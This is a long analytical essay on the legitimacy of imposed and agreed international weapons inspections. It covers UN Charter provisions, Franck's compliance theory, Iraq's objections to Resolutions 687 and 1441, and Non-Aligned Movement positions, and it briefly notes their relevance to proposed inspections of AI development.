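# Imposed and Agreed Inspections: Legitimacy, Compliance and What AI-Developing States Would Obey

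## What makes an inspection regime imposed or agreed, and why legitimacy might matter

In an international inspection, officials who answer to an authority outside a state examine its sites, materials and records. Governments have used inspections since the First World War to check that other governments keep to limits on weapons, and since the 1950s to check that civilian nuclear plants do not supply weapons programmes. An imposed regime gets its legal force from a decision by others, either the victors in a war or the United Nations (UN) Security Council, the fifteen-member body with primary responsibility for international peace. An agreed regime gets its legal force from a treaty that the inspected state has joined, or from that state's invitation.

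Critics of imposed inspection regimes object that they violate the principle that states are equal. A separate, practical claim is that states cooperate longer and more fully with inspections they have agreed to. Both arguments matter again because of proposals for international checks on the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), many of them modelled on nuclear inspection. Nobody has settled what authority would allow an inspector to enter an American or a Chinese data centre.

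Most of the modern record comes from a few bodies. In 1991 the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. In December 1999 it replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material under treaties called safeguards agreements, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has verified the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. "Imposed" and "agreed" describe the inspectors' mandate, not the inspectors themselves. For example, Iraq had an ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and after the 1991 war the Council gave the same agency the nuclear part of the disarmament work, with far wider powers that Iraq had no part in drafting.

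### The Charter provisions and the veto

The legal dispute depends on a few articles of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945. Article 2(1) bases the UN on the sovereign equality of its members, meaning that all have the same legal standing. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which covers threats to the peace. Article 39, which opens that chapter, empowers the Security Council to determine that such a threat exists. Article 41 then allows the Council to order measures short of force, such as sanctions, and Article 42 allows military action. Neither article mentions inspection, though the list of measures in Article 41 is not exhaustive. Article 25 commits all members to carry out the Council's decisions.

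In practice, Article 2(7) gives states little protection against unwanted inspectors. The political scientist Ian Hurd (2014) explains in *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law* that the Council itself judges whether a threat to international peace exists, and that such a threat is by definition no longer a domestic matter. This judgment is political and does not imply that the state broke the law, so a government gains little by proving that it violated no treaty, and it cannot appeal. The Council has also broadened what counts as a threat over time, deciding that the small-arms trade, drug trafficking and loosely regulated financial flows could threaten the peace.

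Article 103 of the UN Charter ranks obligations under the Charter above those under any other treaty, so a state also cannot cite the narrower terms of its safeguards agreement to refuse a broader demand from the Security Council. The International Court of Justice took this view provisionally in 1992, when Libya relied on an aviation treaty to resist the Council's demand that it surrender two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing.

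The Security Council can order inspectors into 188 of the UN's 193 member states against their will, but not into its five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27(3), a substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, including the concurring votes of the permanent members. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but no such duty applies under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto any enforcement decision against itself. Hurd treats the veto as indispensable because a Council able to act against the strongest states would likely drive them to oppose or abandon the organisation. This explains the privilege well, but it still leaves states unequally exposed to imposed inspections. A lawyer can correctly answer that sovereign equality means equal legal standing and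 that every member accepted a Charter containing both Article 2(1) and the veto, but no state had the option of joining without the veto.

### How much consent is consent?

That answer complicates the distinction, because if all members promised in advance to obey the Council, even an imposed regime rests on a kind of consent. Hurd stresses the advance promise, while the law professor Andrew Guzman (2011), in *The Consent Problem in International Law*, classifies the Council under non-consensual law. The disagreement disappears once we specify what the state consented to. A state that joins the UN consents to an authority with open-ended powers, perhaps decades before anyone thinks of inspecting it, whereas a state that signs a safeguards agreement consents to particular inspections on terms its government has read.

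Specific consent also varies in quality, chiefly with what a refusal would have cost.

| Degree of consent | Source of legal force | Likely price of refusal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms dictated after defeat | Peace treaty or Council decision drafted by others | Renewed war, occupation or continued sanctions | Germany, 1919; Iraq, 1991 |
| Acceptance under pressure | Treaty or agreement that the state signs | Threatened strikes or sanctions | Syria, 2013 |
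| Treaty membership | Treaty open to states generally | Suspicion, lost trade or technology | Most members of the IAEA and the OPCW |
| Free invitation | The state's own request | Little or nothing | South Africa, 1993 |

The first row covers regimes that are imposed in the strict sense, although the inspected state often formally accepts the terms. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles, and Iraq accepted Resolution 687, the Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991. The other rows are agreed regimes in law, although a government that signs under threat of attack may feel much as a defeated one does. Treaty law draws only one line across this range, in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which voids a treaty that a state obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. The rule does not cover pressure that the Security Council has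 authorised, and the conference that adopted the Convention dealt with economic coercion only in a separate declaration. Agreements in the second row can therefore be legally valid even if the signatory does not think they deserve obedience.

### Franck's compliance pull

Legitimacy here means the belief of those addressed by a rule or body that they ought to obey it, apart from fear or gain. Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, built the best-known theory of how legitimacy works between states. His *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) begins with the surprising fact that nations obey international law, sometimes against their short-term interest, though little coercive authority supports it. His answer was that a legitimate rule "exerts a pull toward compliance". The phrase comes from his 1990 book, and *Security Council Resolution 678 and Persian Gulf Decision Making*,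 an article on the Council's authorisation of the 1991 Gulf War, quotes it as its starting point. The pull exists when states believe that the rule, or the institution behind it, came into being and operates by generally accepted principles of right process.

Franck (1995) argues in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* that the strength of a rule's pull toward compliance depends on four properties. The first is determinacy, which means that the rule conveys a clear message about what it requires. The 1958 convention on the continental shelf let states claim the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that as far as they could exploit it, which Franck thought amounted to no rule at all. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea fixed distances and depths. Clear wording makes it harder for a state to excuse a breach. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s over acts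 that included the mining of its harbours, Washington held a reservation exempting any matter that it determined to be domestic. Its lawyers never used the reservation, because nobody wanted to argue before fifteen judges that attacks on Nicaraguan harbours were an American domestic affair. They relied on weaker defences and lost. An imposed regime can do well on determinacy. In August 1991 the Security Council demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" from Iraq, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state facing a challenge inspection to negotiate over what the inspectors see.

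Symbolic validation covers the cues (ritual, emblem, age) that mark a rule as part of the wider order. Franck's example is the lightly armed UN peacekeeper, whose presence restrains armies far more than his weapons could. An inspector in a UN vehicle presumably has some of the same authority. But Franck says the symbol works badly between enemies who have not resolved to stop fighting, which suggests that UN markings will give an inspector little authority with a hostile host.

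Imposed regimes are weakest on coherence, which means treating like cases alike and connecting with the principles behind other rules. Franck puts the bill of attainder, a law aimed at a single case, at the bottom of his scale; the US Constitution forbids such laws. He also imagines a scheme that forgives the debts of countries whose names begin with A to M. Distinctions are acceptable where a general principle supports them. World trade rules, for example, require equal treatment of all partners but permit preferences for the poorest, because the exception serves the same purpose as the rule. Inspections ordered for one state can pass this test if the Security Council would order them for the next state in the same position. It will not do so for its five permanent members, because each has a veto. The veto exists to keep the great powers inside the organisation, which has nothing to do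 with who needs inspecting. Agreed regimes vary in coherence. The Chemical Weapons Convention lays the same basic duties on all its members, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty demands safeguards only from those without nuclear weapons.

Adherence, finally, is a rule's vertical link to the procedures by which a community makes and interprets its rules. A tax code gains legitimacy from being passed under the constitution, and a treaty from the general rule that treaties bind. Franck calls consent historically necessary to a rule's legitimacy but "not necessarily sufficient", so his theory of right process does not simply favour whatever states have signed. He also notes that the duty to keep agreements cannot itself come from an agreement, since a state could then escape all its treaties by renouncing that one. The duty comes with membership of the community of states, as does the equality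 of states, which he places among the same ultimate rules. His closing illustration of adherence is the Security Council, which opens its resolutions by citing the Charter articles and earlier resolutions that authorise them, and does so, he thinks, to encourage compliance.

A Council demand for inspections therefore has as good a pedigree as a treaty. The objector who invokes equality and the Council that invokes the Charter both appeal to the top of Franck's hierarchy, and he gives no formula for weighing a strong pedigree against poor coherence. It also matters whose obedience is at stake. Franck has the wider community of states in mind when he discusses those preambles. An imposed regime needs that community too, because other governments must keep up the sanctions, and they may find the demand legitimate even if the inspected state does not.

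### Coercion, self-interest and other explanations

Franck opens his discussion with Tom Tyler's research on why people in American communities obey the law. Applying this research to governments requires assuming that a state can be treated as a single actor capable of feeling bound by a rule. Ian Hurd (1999) makes this assumption openly in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* and admits that it is contentious. Hurd's contribution was to separate legitimacy, the belief that a rule ought to be obeyed, from fear of punishment and calculated self-interest, the two motives for obedience that political scientists more readily attribute to states.

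Each motive should produce a different pattern of compliance. Where states comply because they are coerced, Hurd expects heavy spending on surveillance and little compliance when the enforcer is not looking. Coercion also breeds resentment, so each use of it makes unforced compliance less likely later, and it works poorly for tasks that need "creativity or enthusiasm" from the subordinate. Inspection is such a task because inspectors depend on the host government to declare what it has, find old records and produce the engineers who remember past work. A resentful government can obey every explicit order and still volunteer nothing. A state that complies out of self-interest should stop when compliance no longer benefits it on balance, and only a belief in the regime's legitimacy gives it a reason to continue after that point.

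In practice, coercion, self-interest and legitimacy mix, and Hurd concedes that nobody can observe an actor's motives directly. Because a threat changes what is in an actor's interest, coercion and self-interest often predict the same behaviour. Legitimacy can even work against inspectors, because a government convinced that sovereign equality forbids an inspection may resist on principle, though resisting harms its interests in some way. An observer who counts only refusals would wrongly group that government with those that are cheating.

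Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American scholars of international law who wrote together in the 1990s, doubted that motive explained most treaty breaches. They argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they make, and usually break them because of ambiguous language, a lack of administrative and technical capacity, or the slow pace of change inside governments. On this view, clarification and help would usually work better than punishment. This is a useful warning for inspectors, because a gap in a declaration may only mean that records were lost. The argument applies less well to a government running a secret weapons programme, which knows what the rule means and can obey it. It also concerns treaties that states chose to join, so it gives no reason to expect the same good intentions towards terms dictated after a defeat.

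Guzman argues that international law relies too heavily on consent. If any state can stay outside a new rule by withholding consent, he reasons, only changes that benefit every affected state can pass, and reforms that would help most states but not all of them fail. He considers the Council too weak a counterweight and cites the European Union, whose members let common institutions take some decisions over the objection of individual governments, as the conspicuous exception. The inspection record supports the concern that relying on consent leaves gaps in coverage. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An agreed regime may well get better cooperation from its members but miss the states that others most want to inspect. Guzman's preferred remedy is to give more weight to the non-binding standards that international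 bodies issue, but it is hard to see how these would get inspectors into a site that a state refuses to open.

### Four measures of cooperation

Comparing imposed and agreed regimes requires a standard for good cooperation. Benedict Kingsbury, in *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions*, challenges the habit of defining compliance as mere "correspondence of behavior with legal rules". His objection matters for inspections because the rules differ so much. A state with a narrow safeguards agreement can comply perfectly and still show inspectors less than Iraq did during its worst disputes with UNSCOM. Four measures make the cases easier to compare.

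- **Access given** is how far inspectors reach the places, people and documents they ask for, and how quickly.
- **Completeness of declarations** is the share of what the state held, so far as anyone later established it, that the state had disclosed before others found it.
- **Duration of cooperation** runs from the first inspections until the state ends or seriously restricts them.
- **Conduct when cooperation becomes costly** is what the state does when a request touches something it badly wants to keep, or when the threat or reward that first brought it in has gone.

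Access is the easiest of these measures to observe and to obtain by force, so a good score on it reveals little about legitimacy. Declarations are better evidence because outsiders can rarely force a state to disclose things they do not know exist, although a poor score may reflect the incapacity the Chayeses describe rather than unwillingness. Duration makes agreed regimes look better than they are if states sign only what they already meant to do. The last measure comes closest to separating Hurd's motives, but evidence for it is the scarcest, since a state with no weapons programme and little to hide can host inspectors for forty years without ever facing the test.

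## What Iraq and the Non-Aligned Movement objected to

Iraq had a great deal to hide in 1991, and its government objected in writing before any inspector arrived. On 3 April, five weeks after the American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait and stopped fighting, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of a permanent ceasefire. Iraq had fifteen days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and any material usable in nuclear weapons. Inspectors could then visit the declared sites and any others the Special Commission chose.

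Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, answered three days later in a long letter (UN document S/22456), published in Spanish as the United Nations' *Cartas idénticas de fecha 6 de abril de 1991* (1991). The letter contains nearly all the arguments that lawyers and diplomats make against imposed inspection. Yet Hussein objected to a border, sanctions, reparations and a disarmament order that applied only to Iraq, not to foreign experts inspecting Iraqi factories.

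### The letter of 6 April 1991

Hussein charged that the Council affirmed Iraq's sovereignty in the resolution's preamble but attacked it in the provisions, in a way that even the sponsors admitted was unprecedented. His first example was the Council's demand that Iraq and Kuwait respect the border in the Agreed Minutes they had signed in 1963. The Council also asked the Secretary-General to help mark that border on the ground. Hussein replied that states settle borders by agreement, that Iraq had never ratified the minutes, and that the Council itself had told the two countries to negotiate in Resolution 660 of August 1990. He added that the Council had taken away Iraq's chance to accept the border voluntarily.

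He then wrote that Iraq had signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas and germ warfare and applied all the provisions of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which it was a party. Inspectors established within months that the claim about the treaty was false. His stronger point was that the Council had ordered Iraq to destroy its unconventional weapons but had left every other state in the region, including Israel, free to keep theirs. In 1981, after Israeli aircraft bombed an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards, the Council had passed Resolution 487, which called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to the agency and said that Iraq deserved redress. Nobody had enforced either part with anything like the energy now directed at Iraq. Hussein also noticed smaller inequalities, such as a demilitarised zone that reached ten kilometres into Iraq but only five into Kuwait, although the ground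 on both sides of the border was flat.

Hussein objected that most of the sanctions remained in force. The Council had imposed them in August 1990 because Iraq would not leave Kuwait, but Iraqi forces had now left and Baghdad had accepted all the earlier resolutions. The Council proposed to lift the remaining sanctions in stages over a period it did not specify, and Hussein thought this gave a few influential members the power to prolong them for political reasons. His last numbered point was that many of the arrangements still had to be worked out, and that the text did not say clearly whether Iraq, the state most affected, would take part in the consultations.

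After these objections, Iraq wrote in one short clause that it had no alternative but to accept. This was a weak basis for a ceasefire, because paragraph 33 of the resolution made the ceasefire depend on official notice of Iraq's acceptance. The Council's President therefore met Iraq's ambassador on 8 April. The UN Security Council recorded that the ambassador confirmed the letter meant an irrevocable and unqualified acceptance. He later passed on the approval of Iraq's National Assembly and confirmed that the Revolutionary Command Council, the country's highest authority, had made the decision binding in Iraqi law. On 11 April the President declared the ceasefire effective. Six pages of protest seem hard to reconcile with an acceptance "without qualifying conditions", but both sides needed the ceasefire and had no reason to press the question.

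### The letters of 2002

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. On 16 September 2002 Iraq's new foreign minister, Naji Sabri, told Secretary-General Kofi Annan that they could return without conditions. His letter, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Iraq Letter to UN Secretary-General on Weapons Inspections & US/Russia Reaction* (2002), is short and mild. Sabri presented the decision as a response to appeals from Annan, the Arab League and friendly governments. This made Iraq seem to be granting a request, while the Council thought Iraq had a duty to admit the inspectors. Hussein had used sovereignty to attack the Council's terms in 1991, but Sabri mentioned it only once, near the end, when he reminded UN members to respect it under Article 2 of the Charter. The White House called the letter a tactical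 step.

Eight weeks later the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)* (2002), adopted under Chapter VII, found Iraq in "material breach" of Resolution 687. All fifteen members voted for it, including Syria. Iraq's correspondence was no longer mild. In *Iraq Letter to UN Secretary-General, November 13*, Sabri (2002) wrote that Iraq would deal with the resolution "despite its bad contents" to spare its people harm. He said that Iraq would take into account how the inspectors behaved, including whether they respected its dignity and security, and he wanted someone to supervise them. Iraq had reason to be suspicious, since American intelligence had used UNSCOM in the 1990s. Sabri also demanded that the Council apply its disarmament plans to Israel and then to the whole Middle East.

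Sabri saved his legal objections for a second letter, dated 23 November. Commenting on individual paragraphs of the resolution in *Excerpts from Iraqi Foreign Minister's Letter*, he complained that the Council had assumed the existence of weapons programmes for which Washington and London had shown no credible proof. He also attacked the paragraph that would treat false statements by Iraq as a further material breach, because it presumed that Iraq might lie. An Iraqi letter from the same month, published by the website Al-Bab, discusses at length an exchange among Council members on 7 November. Mexico's representative had asked why the American draft did not mention lifting sanctions or a regional zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and found the explanation unconvincing.

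Iraq's treatment of Resolution 687 in the November letters is surprising. Hussein had called the resolution an assault on the Charter, but eleven years later Sabri told Annan that it remained the "final word and reference", with obligations for both Iraq and the Secretary-General. Facing invasion, Iraq may simply have preferred a resolution that promised an end to sanctions to Resolution 1441, which contained a threat, rather than having come to see the older resolution as legitimate. Still, Iraq was by then arguing within the Council's rules and asking the Council to meet its own obligations.

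### No consent, unequal treatment, unfair procedure

Hussein and Sabri combined three complaints that have different remedies. They objected that Iraq never agreed to the regime, that the Council treated Iraq worse than states in a similar position, and that the Council used an unfair process and kept too much discretion for itself. A negotiated text would satisfy the first complaint, inspections in Israel would satisfy the second, and a hearing with clear conditions for release would satisfy the third.

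The complaint about consent is the weakest in law. Iraq was an original member of the UN, so Article 25 of the Charter bound it from the start to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in domestic affairs, but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and the Council stated in Resolution 687 that it was acting under that chapter. One could argue that the UN's founders did not have compulsory disarmament in mind when they wrote of enforcement measures. Even so, Iraq could hardly call its arsenal a domestic affair when it had just annexed one neighbour and fired missiles at other countries.

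The wording of the resolution shows how far the Council thought its power to command went. It "decides" that Iraq shall accept inspection and the destruction of its weapons, but only "invites" Iraq to ratify the Biological Weapons Convention and to reaffirm its duties under the Geneva Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Treaty membership apparently remained Iraq's choice, though the resolution left it few others. The sponsors also cited earlier consent where they could find it. In the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Eighty-First Meeting* (1991), the American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, defended the border by pointing out that Kuwait had registered the 1963 minutes with the UN and that Iraq had never protested. India's ambassador said his country would never support an arbitrary boundary, and voted in favour because he thought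 the Council was recognising a line that two sovereign states had already agreed.

Unequal treatment is a better complaint, although the law gives it no more support. Article 2(1) does not oblige the Council to treat every state that holds dangerous weapons alike, and no court can strike down a Chapter VII decision for inconsistency. The two resolutions that Hussein compared also had different legal force. In 1981 the Council "called upon" Israel to accept safeguards without invoking Chapter VII. In 1991 it invoked Chapter VII and listed its reasons for singling Iraq out: the invasion of Kuwait, earlier use of chemical weapons, threats to use them again, missile attacks, and reports of an illegal attempt to obtain nuclear material. Hussein answered that Iraq had not used such weapons, which was true of the war over Kuwait but not of the war against Iran in the 1980s.

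The complaint about equality is also in tension with the complaint about consent. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so nobody could accuse it of violating it. To treat Israel as it treated Iraq, the Council would have had to send inspectors into a second country against its will. Iraq's ambassador, Abdul Amir al-Anbari, told the Council before the vote that its plan would fail unless a comprehensive programme to disarm the entire region followed, and Sabri asked for much the same in 2002. A government that makes this demand cannot also hold that sovereign equality forbids imposed inspection, because it is asking the Council to impose inspection on more countries, on equal terms.

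The Council met the Charter's minimum procedural requirements. Article 32 entitles a state that is party to a dispute before the Council to join the discussion without a vote, and al-Anbari spoke at length on 3 April. But he was commenting on a finished draft, minutes before the Council voted. Non-aligned members had been able to negotiate with the sponsors. India's ambassador said that some of his country's ideas had gone into the text, while Cuba's called the talks on compensation fruitless. Hussein's grievance about later consultations also has a basis in the wording of Resolution 687. The resolution required the Secretary-General to consult Iraq and Kuwait about the border observers, but for the plan to set up the Special Commission it required him to consult "the appropriate Governments", without making clear whether Iraq was one of them.

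The most serious procedural problem was how the sanctions would end. The ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would end upon "Council agreement" that Iraq had completed its disarmament. This required a new decision, so any permanent member could keep the ban in place by refusing to agree, however much Iraq had done and whatever the other fourteen members thought. The conditions for lifting the remaining restrictions on what Iraq could buy were even less definite. The Council would review those restrictions every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", which could cover almost anything. Pickering described this as a dynamic and flexible process that gave Iraq an incentive to comply quickly. Hussein saw it as an open-ended grant of discretion to Iraq's enemies. Both descriptions fit the text, but the incentive would be much weaker if Iraq doubted that the sanctions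 would ever be lifted.

### What acceptance under pressure was worth

Iraq's acceptance had less legal effect than its formality suggests. Paragraph 33 made acceptance a condition of the ceasefire, but the duties to declare and disarm did not depend on it. If Hussein had refused, Iraq would have owed the same obligations, and hostilities would have remained suspended without a formal ceasefire. The argument from duress fails for the same reason. The Vienna Convention's rule on coerced treaties would not obviously have helped Iraq either, although al-Anbari argued that the bombing of power stations and water systems had gone far beyond the force that the Council authorised. Article 75 of the Convention also preserves obligations that fall on an aggressor as a result of measures under the Charter. Even if Iraq had persuaded a court to set its acceptance aside, the Chapter VII decision would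 have remained in force and the ceasefire would have lapsed.

Iraq's acceptance of the ceasefire terms helped its opponents more than it helped Iraq. "Material breach", the phrase the Council used in 2002, comes from the law of treaties, where a serious violation by one party allows the others to suspend the treaty. In March 2003 the British government used similar reasoning to argue that Iraq had broken the ceasefire terms and so revived the authority to use force that the Council had granted in 1990. Many international lawyers rejected this argument because the ceasefire belonged to the Council and only the Council could end it. Still, the argument shows that a state that accepts terms under pressure may later be accused of breaking its word, even if it had no say over those terms.

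Iraq's acceptance is no evidence that it believed it ought to obey, and Hussein deliberately made this plain. But his letter is also poor evidence that Iraq believed it had no obligation to obey, because a regime that means to keep its weapons has good reason to complain of double standards whether or not it cares about them. Hussein's false statement about the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a reason not to take the rest of the letter as a sincere account of Baghdad's thinking.

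Part of the equality complaint still has merit, even though it failed in law and the government that made it acted in bad faith. In Franck's terms it is a complaint about coherence, and the Council could have answered it with the general principle that a state which attacks its neighbours and uses poison gas forfeits the right to such weapons. The Council's members were reluctant to state that as a general principle. Pickering told them that the resolution was "tailored exclusively to these circumstances". He said so to calm governments that feared becoming the next case, and Ecuador's ambassador, for one, welcomed the assurance that the border decision set no precedent. For Iraq the same assurance confirmed the grievance, because it was complaining about a measure that applied to one state and would never apply to another. The Council could not easily reassure other governments in this way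 while also persuading Iraq that it was applying a general rule.

Even some permanent members partly agreed. France's ambassador said his government had insisted on viewing Iraq's disarmament as part of measures for the whole region, though it agreed to confine them to Iraq for the time being. China wanted a "balanced-and-comprehensive" approach to arms in the Middle East. The result was paragraph 14, in which the Council "takes note" that Iraq's disarmament is a step towards a regional zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but does not order anyone to act. Cuba's ambassador predicted that history would show how much of a joke the paragraph was.

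### How non-aligned members voted in 1991

States that had no weapons programmes to protect are better judges than Iraq of whether its complaints had merit. Many of them belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group founded in 1961 by countries outside the Cold War alliances. Most of its members are in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and many are former colonies that remember foreign officials arriving uninvited. Seven NAM members sat on the Security Council in April 1991. Côte d'Ivoire, India, Zaire and Zimbabwe voted for Resolution 687, Cuba voted against it, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The resolution passed by twelve votes to one.

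The speeches of Cuba, Ecuador and Yemen do not support counting them as opponents of imposed inspections. Ecuador's ambassador, José Ayala Lasso, called the disarmament measures "essentially constructive" and a response to an objective reality in the region. He abstained because of the border, arguing that Chapter VII lets the Council enforce its resolutions but cannot give it powers that the Charter withholds, and that territorial disputes should normally go to the International Court of Justice. If the Council had voted paragraph by paragraph, he would have objected only to the boundary.

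Yemen's ambassador, al-Ashtal, said that his country supported any action to rid the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. He doubted that disarming Iraq alone would achieve this, and expected it to leave a vacuum that Israel would exploit and other states would race to fill. Of the speakers, he also came closest to the practical argument for consent. He suggested that someone in Iraq or Kuwait might reopen the border question in the distant future because the Council had imposed the line without the two countries' agreement. He applied this prediction about how long imposed terms last to the border but not to the inspectors.

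Cuba objected to nearly everything, and most fundamentally to the procedure. Its ambassador said the Council had no legal, political or moral authority to reinterpret the Charter when it suited one of its members. She said it had taken over questions of compensation that belonged to the Court, and that the General Assembly, if anyone, should decide which UN body had which powers. Even she called the prohibition and elimination of weapons a legitimate goal, but she objected to applying it selectively to one state in a region where another also had such weapons.

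Zimbabwe and India voted in favour but also had reservations. Zimbabwe's ambassador said that some provisions would ordinarily have caused his government enormous discomfort, and that he would have preferred to see the disarmament measures applied across the region. India's ambassador, speaking of future peace arrangements in the Gulf and the Middle East, said that it was not legitimate to use Chapter VII for regional security arrangements, which the countries concerned should negotiate freely. He did not extend this argument to the weapons inspections. Both governments voted yes because they believed the situation was unique.

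### What the Movement said as a body

NAM's collective statements over the next twelve years take the same position. At their Durban summit, which ended on 3 September 1998, the heads of state condemned unilateral military action against members. They had in mind the United States' missile attack on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan two weeks earlier. Sudan's ambassador, Erwa (1998), sent the relevant paragraphs to the Council in *Letter dated 21 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*. In the summit's passages on disarmament, which appear in Disarmament Diplomacy's *NAM Summit* (1998), the heads of state expressed a general preference for dealing with proliferation through "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" and rejected the use of the IAEA's technical aid as a political tool.

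These objections were not to inspection itself, since the same leaders called for Israel to place all its nuclear facilities promptly under full IAEA safeguards. In the text that South Africa's ambassador sent to the UN (Jele, 1998, *Letter dated 7 October 1998 from the Permanent Representative of South Africa*), they based their demand for a nuclear-free Middle East on Resolution 487 and on Resolution 687, which Iraq had called an outrage against the Charter.

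American and British aircraft began bombing Iraq on 16 December 1998, after the chief inspector reported that Baghdad was not cooperating. Two days later NAM issued a statement through its chair, South Africa. *Situation in Iraq* (South African Department of Foreign Affairs, 1998) deplored the strikes as a flagrant disregard of the Charter because the Council had not authorised them. It also said that a durable peace was possible only if all parties fully implemented the Council's resolutions, which included the ones that ordered the inspections.

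In October 2002, with another war approaching, NAM asked the Council for an emergency open debate, which began on 16 October. South Africa's ambassador, speaking for the Movement, said that Council resolutions bind all member states and that none should be exempt (Kumalo, 2002, *Statement to the Security Council by H.E. Ambassador Dumisani S. Kumalo*). He welcomed Iraq's decision to readmit inspectors, expressed full confidence in Hans Blix, who led them, and urged the Council to send them back at once. He said that authorising force against a state that had just declared itself willing to comply would contradict the Charter.

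Kumalo's criticisms were all about how the Council worked. He said the permanent members were negotiating among themselves and shutting out the ten elected members, who bring "credibility and balance" to its decisions, and that this could only erode the Council's authority and legitimacy. He asked for consistent enforcement, resolutions with clear objectives, and benchmarks that a state could meet. He also said that eleven years of open-ended sanctions had brought endless suffering to ordinary Iraqis. Kumalo wanted the inspections to succeed, yet he made much of the same case on procedure as Hussein's angry letter.

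The UN Security Council's *The situation between Iraq and Kuwait* (2002) records that other speakers went further on double standards, often enough that Israel's ambassador replied. But even sympathetic governments did not tell Iraq that it could refuse. McMahon (2002) reported for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that many speakers wanted the Council to send inspectors before considering force, and that many also called on Iraq to give the inspectors unfettered access.

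NAM made its clearest statement at its summit in Kuala Lumpur on 25 February 2003, less than a month before the invasion. Malaysia's chargé d'affaires, Yahya (2003), forwarded it to the UN in *Letter dated 4 March 2003 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* The leaders called on Iraq "to continue to actively comply" with Resolution 1441 and all other relevant resolutions. They rejected war and unilateral action, said that disarmament should lead to the lifting of sanctions, and asked for compliance with paragraph 14 of Resolution 687 through a regional zone that "includes Israel". The wording of paragraph 14 does not support so strong a request. Iraq was itself a member of NAM, which works by consensus, so it had at least not blocked a statement calling on it to comply.

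NAM as a body opposed unauthorised force, open-ended sanctions and selective treatment, but it did not reject the inspections in Iraq. It is harder to judge how much this shows about the inspections' legitimacy. In December 1998 bombs were falling, and in 2002 and 2003 an invasion was near, so a government that wanted to stop a war had good reason to praise the inspectors, because inspections were the most plausible alternative. The votes of April 1991 are better evidence because the fighting had ended, but the members who voted yes insisted that the case was exceptional. Kumalo's remark that no state should be exempt is perhaps the best sign of a settled view, because he accepted the Council's authority to command and asked that it use that authority evenly.

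### The Council as lawmaker

NAM members objected more strongly to Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII on 28 April 2004. In Resolution 687 the Council had used Chapter VII to deal with one state after a war, but Resolution 1540 required every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. Governments normally create general duties of this kind by negotiating a treaty, which any of them can refuse to sign.

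The Council held an open debate on the draft on 22 April, and several non-aligned speakers questioned whether it should make law at all. India warned that combining legislative functions with Chapter VII powers could upset the Council's balance with the General Assembly, where each state has one vote. Pakistan, then an elected member, doubted that a body whose five permanent members have nuclear weapons and vetoes was the right place to write rules on proliferation. The sponsors replied that existing treaties are aimed at governments and barely cover private traffickers, and that a new treaty would take years. They could point to the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had confessed that February to selling nuclear technology abroad.

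The critics obtained a provision in the final text that nothing in the resolution alters a state's rights and duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the chemical and biological weapons conventions, or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW. Pakistan and the other non-aligned members of the Council then voted for the resolution. That August, NAM's foreign ministers cautioned the Council against using its authority to define legislative requirements for member states.

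This objection is almost the reverse of the one about Iraq. Resolution 1540 applies to all states, including the permanent members, so nobody could call it selective in form. Its critics objected that fifteen governments had made law for the rest. Together, the two episodes suggest that equal treatment alone would not make a Council regime acceptable to these states if they had no part in writing it. The objection had limits, though, since the same governments voted for the text once it left existing treaties unchanged.

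On Iran's nuclear programme, NAM applied its preference for treaty bodies to inspections, explicitly favouring an agreed regime over an imposed one. At their Havana summit in September 2006, while the Council was pressing Iran to stop enriching uranium, the heads of state recognised the IAEA as the sole competent authority for verifying safeguards obligations. They wanted all such issues resolved within the agency and encouraged Iran to cooperate with it actively and fully. Later summits, including Tehran in 2012 and Baku in 2019, repeated the position with little change.

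A document that more than a hundred governments adopt by consensus does not reliably predict what any one of them will do. In February 2006 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, but the NAM members that voted in favour included India, Egypt and the two states that had abstained on Resolution 687, Ecuador and Yemen.

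## How Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991 complied with imposed inspections

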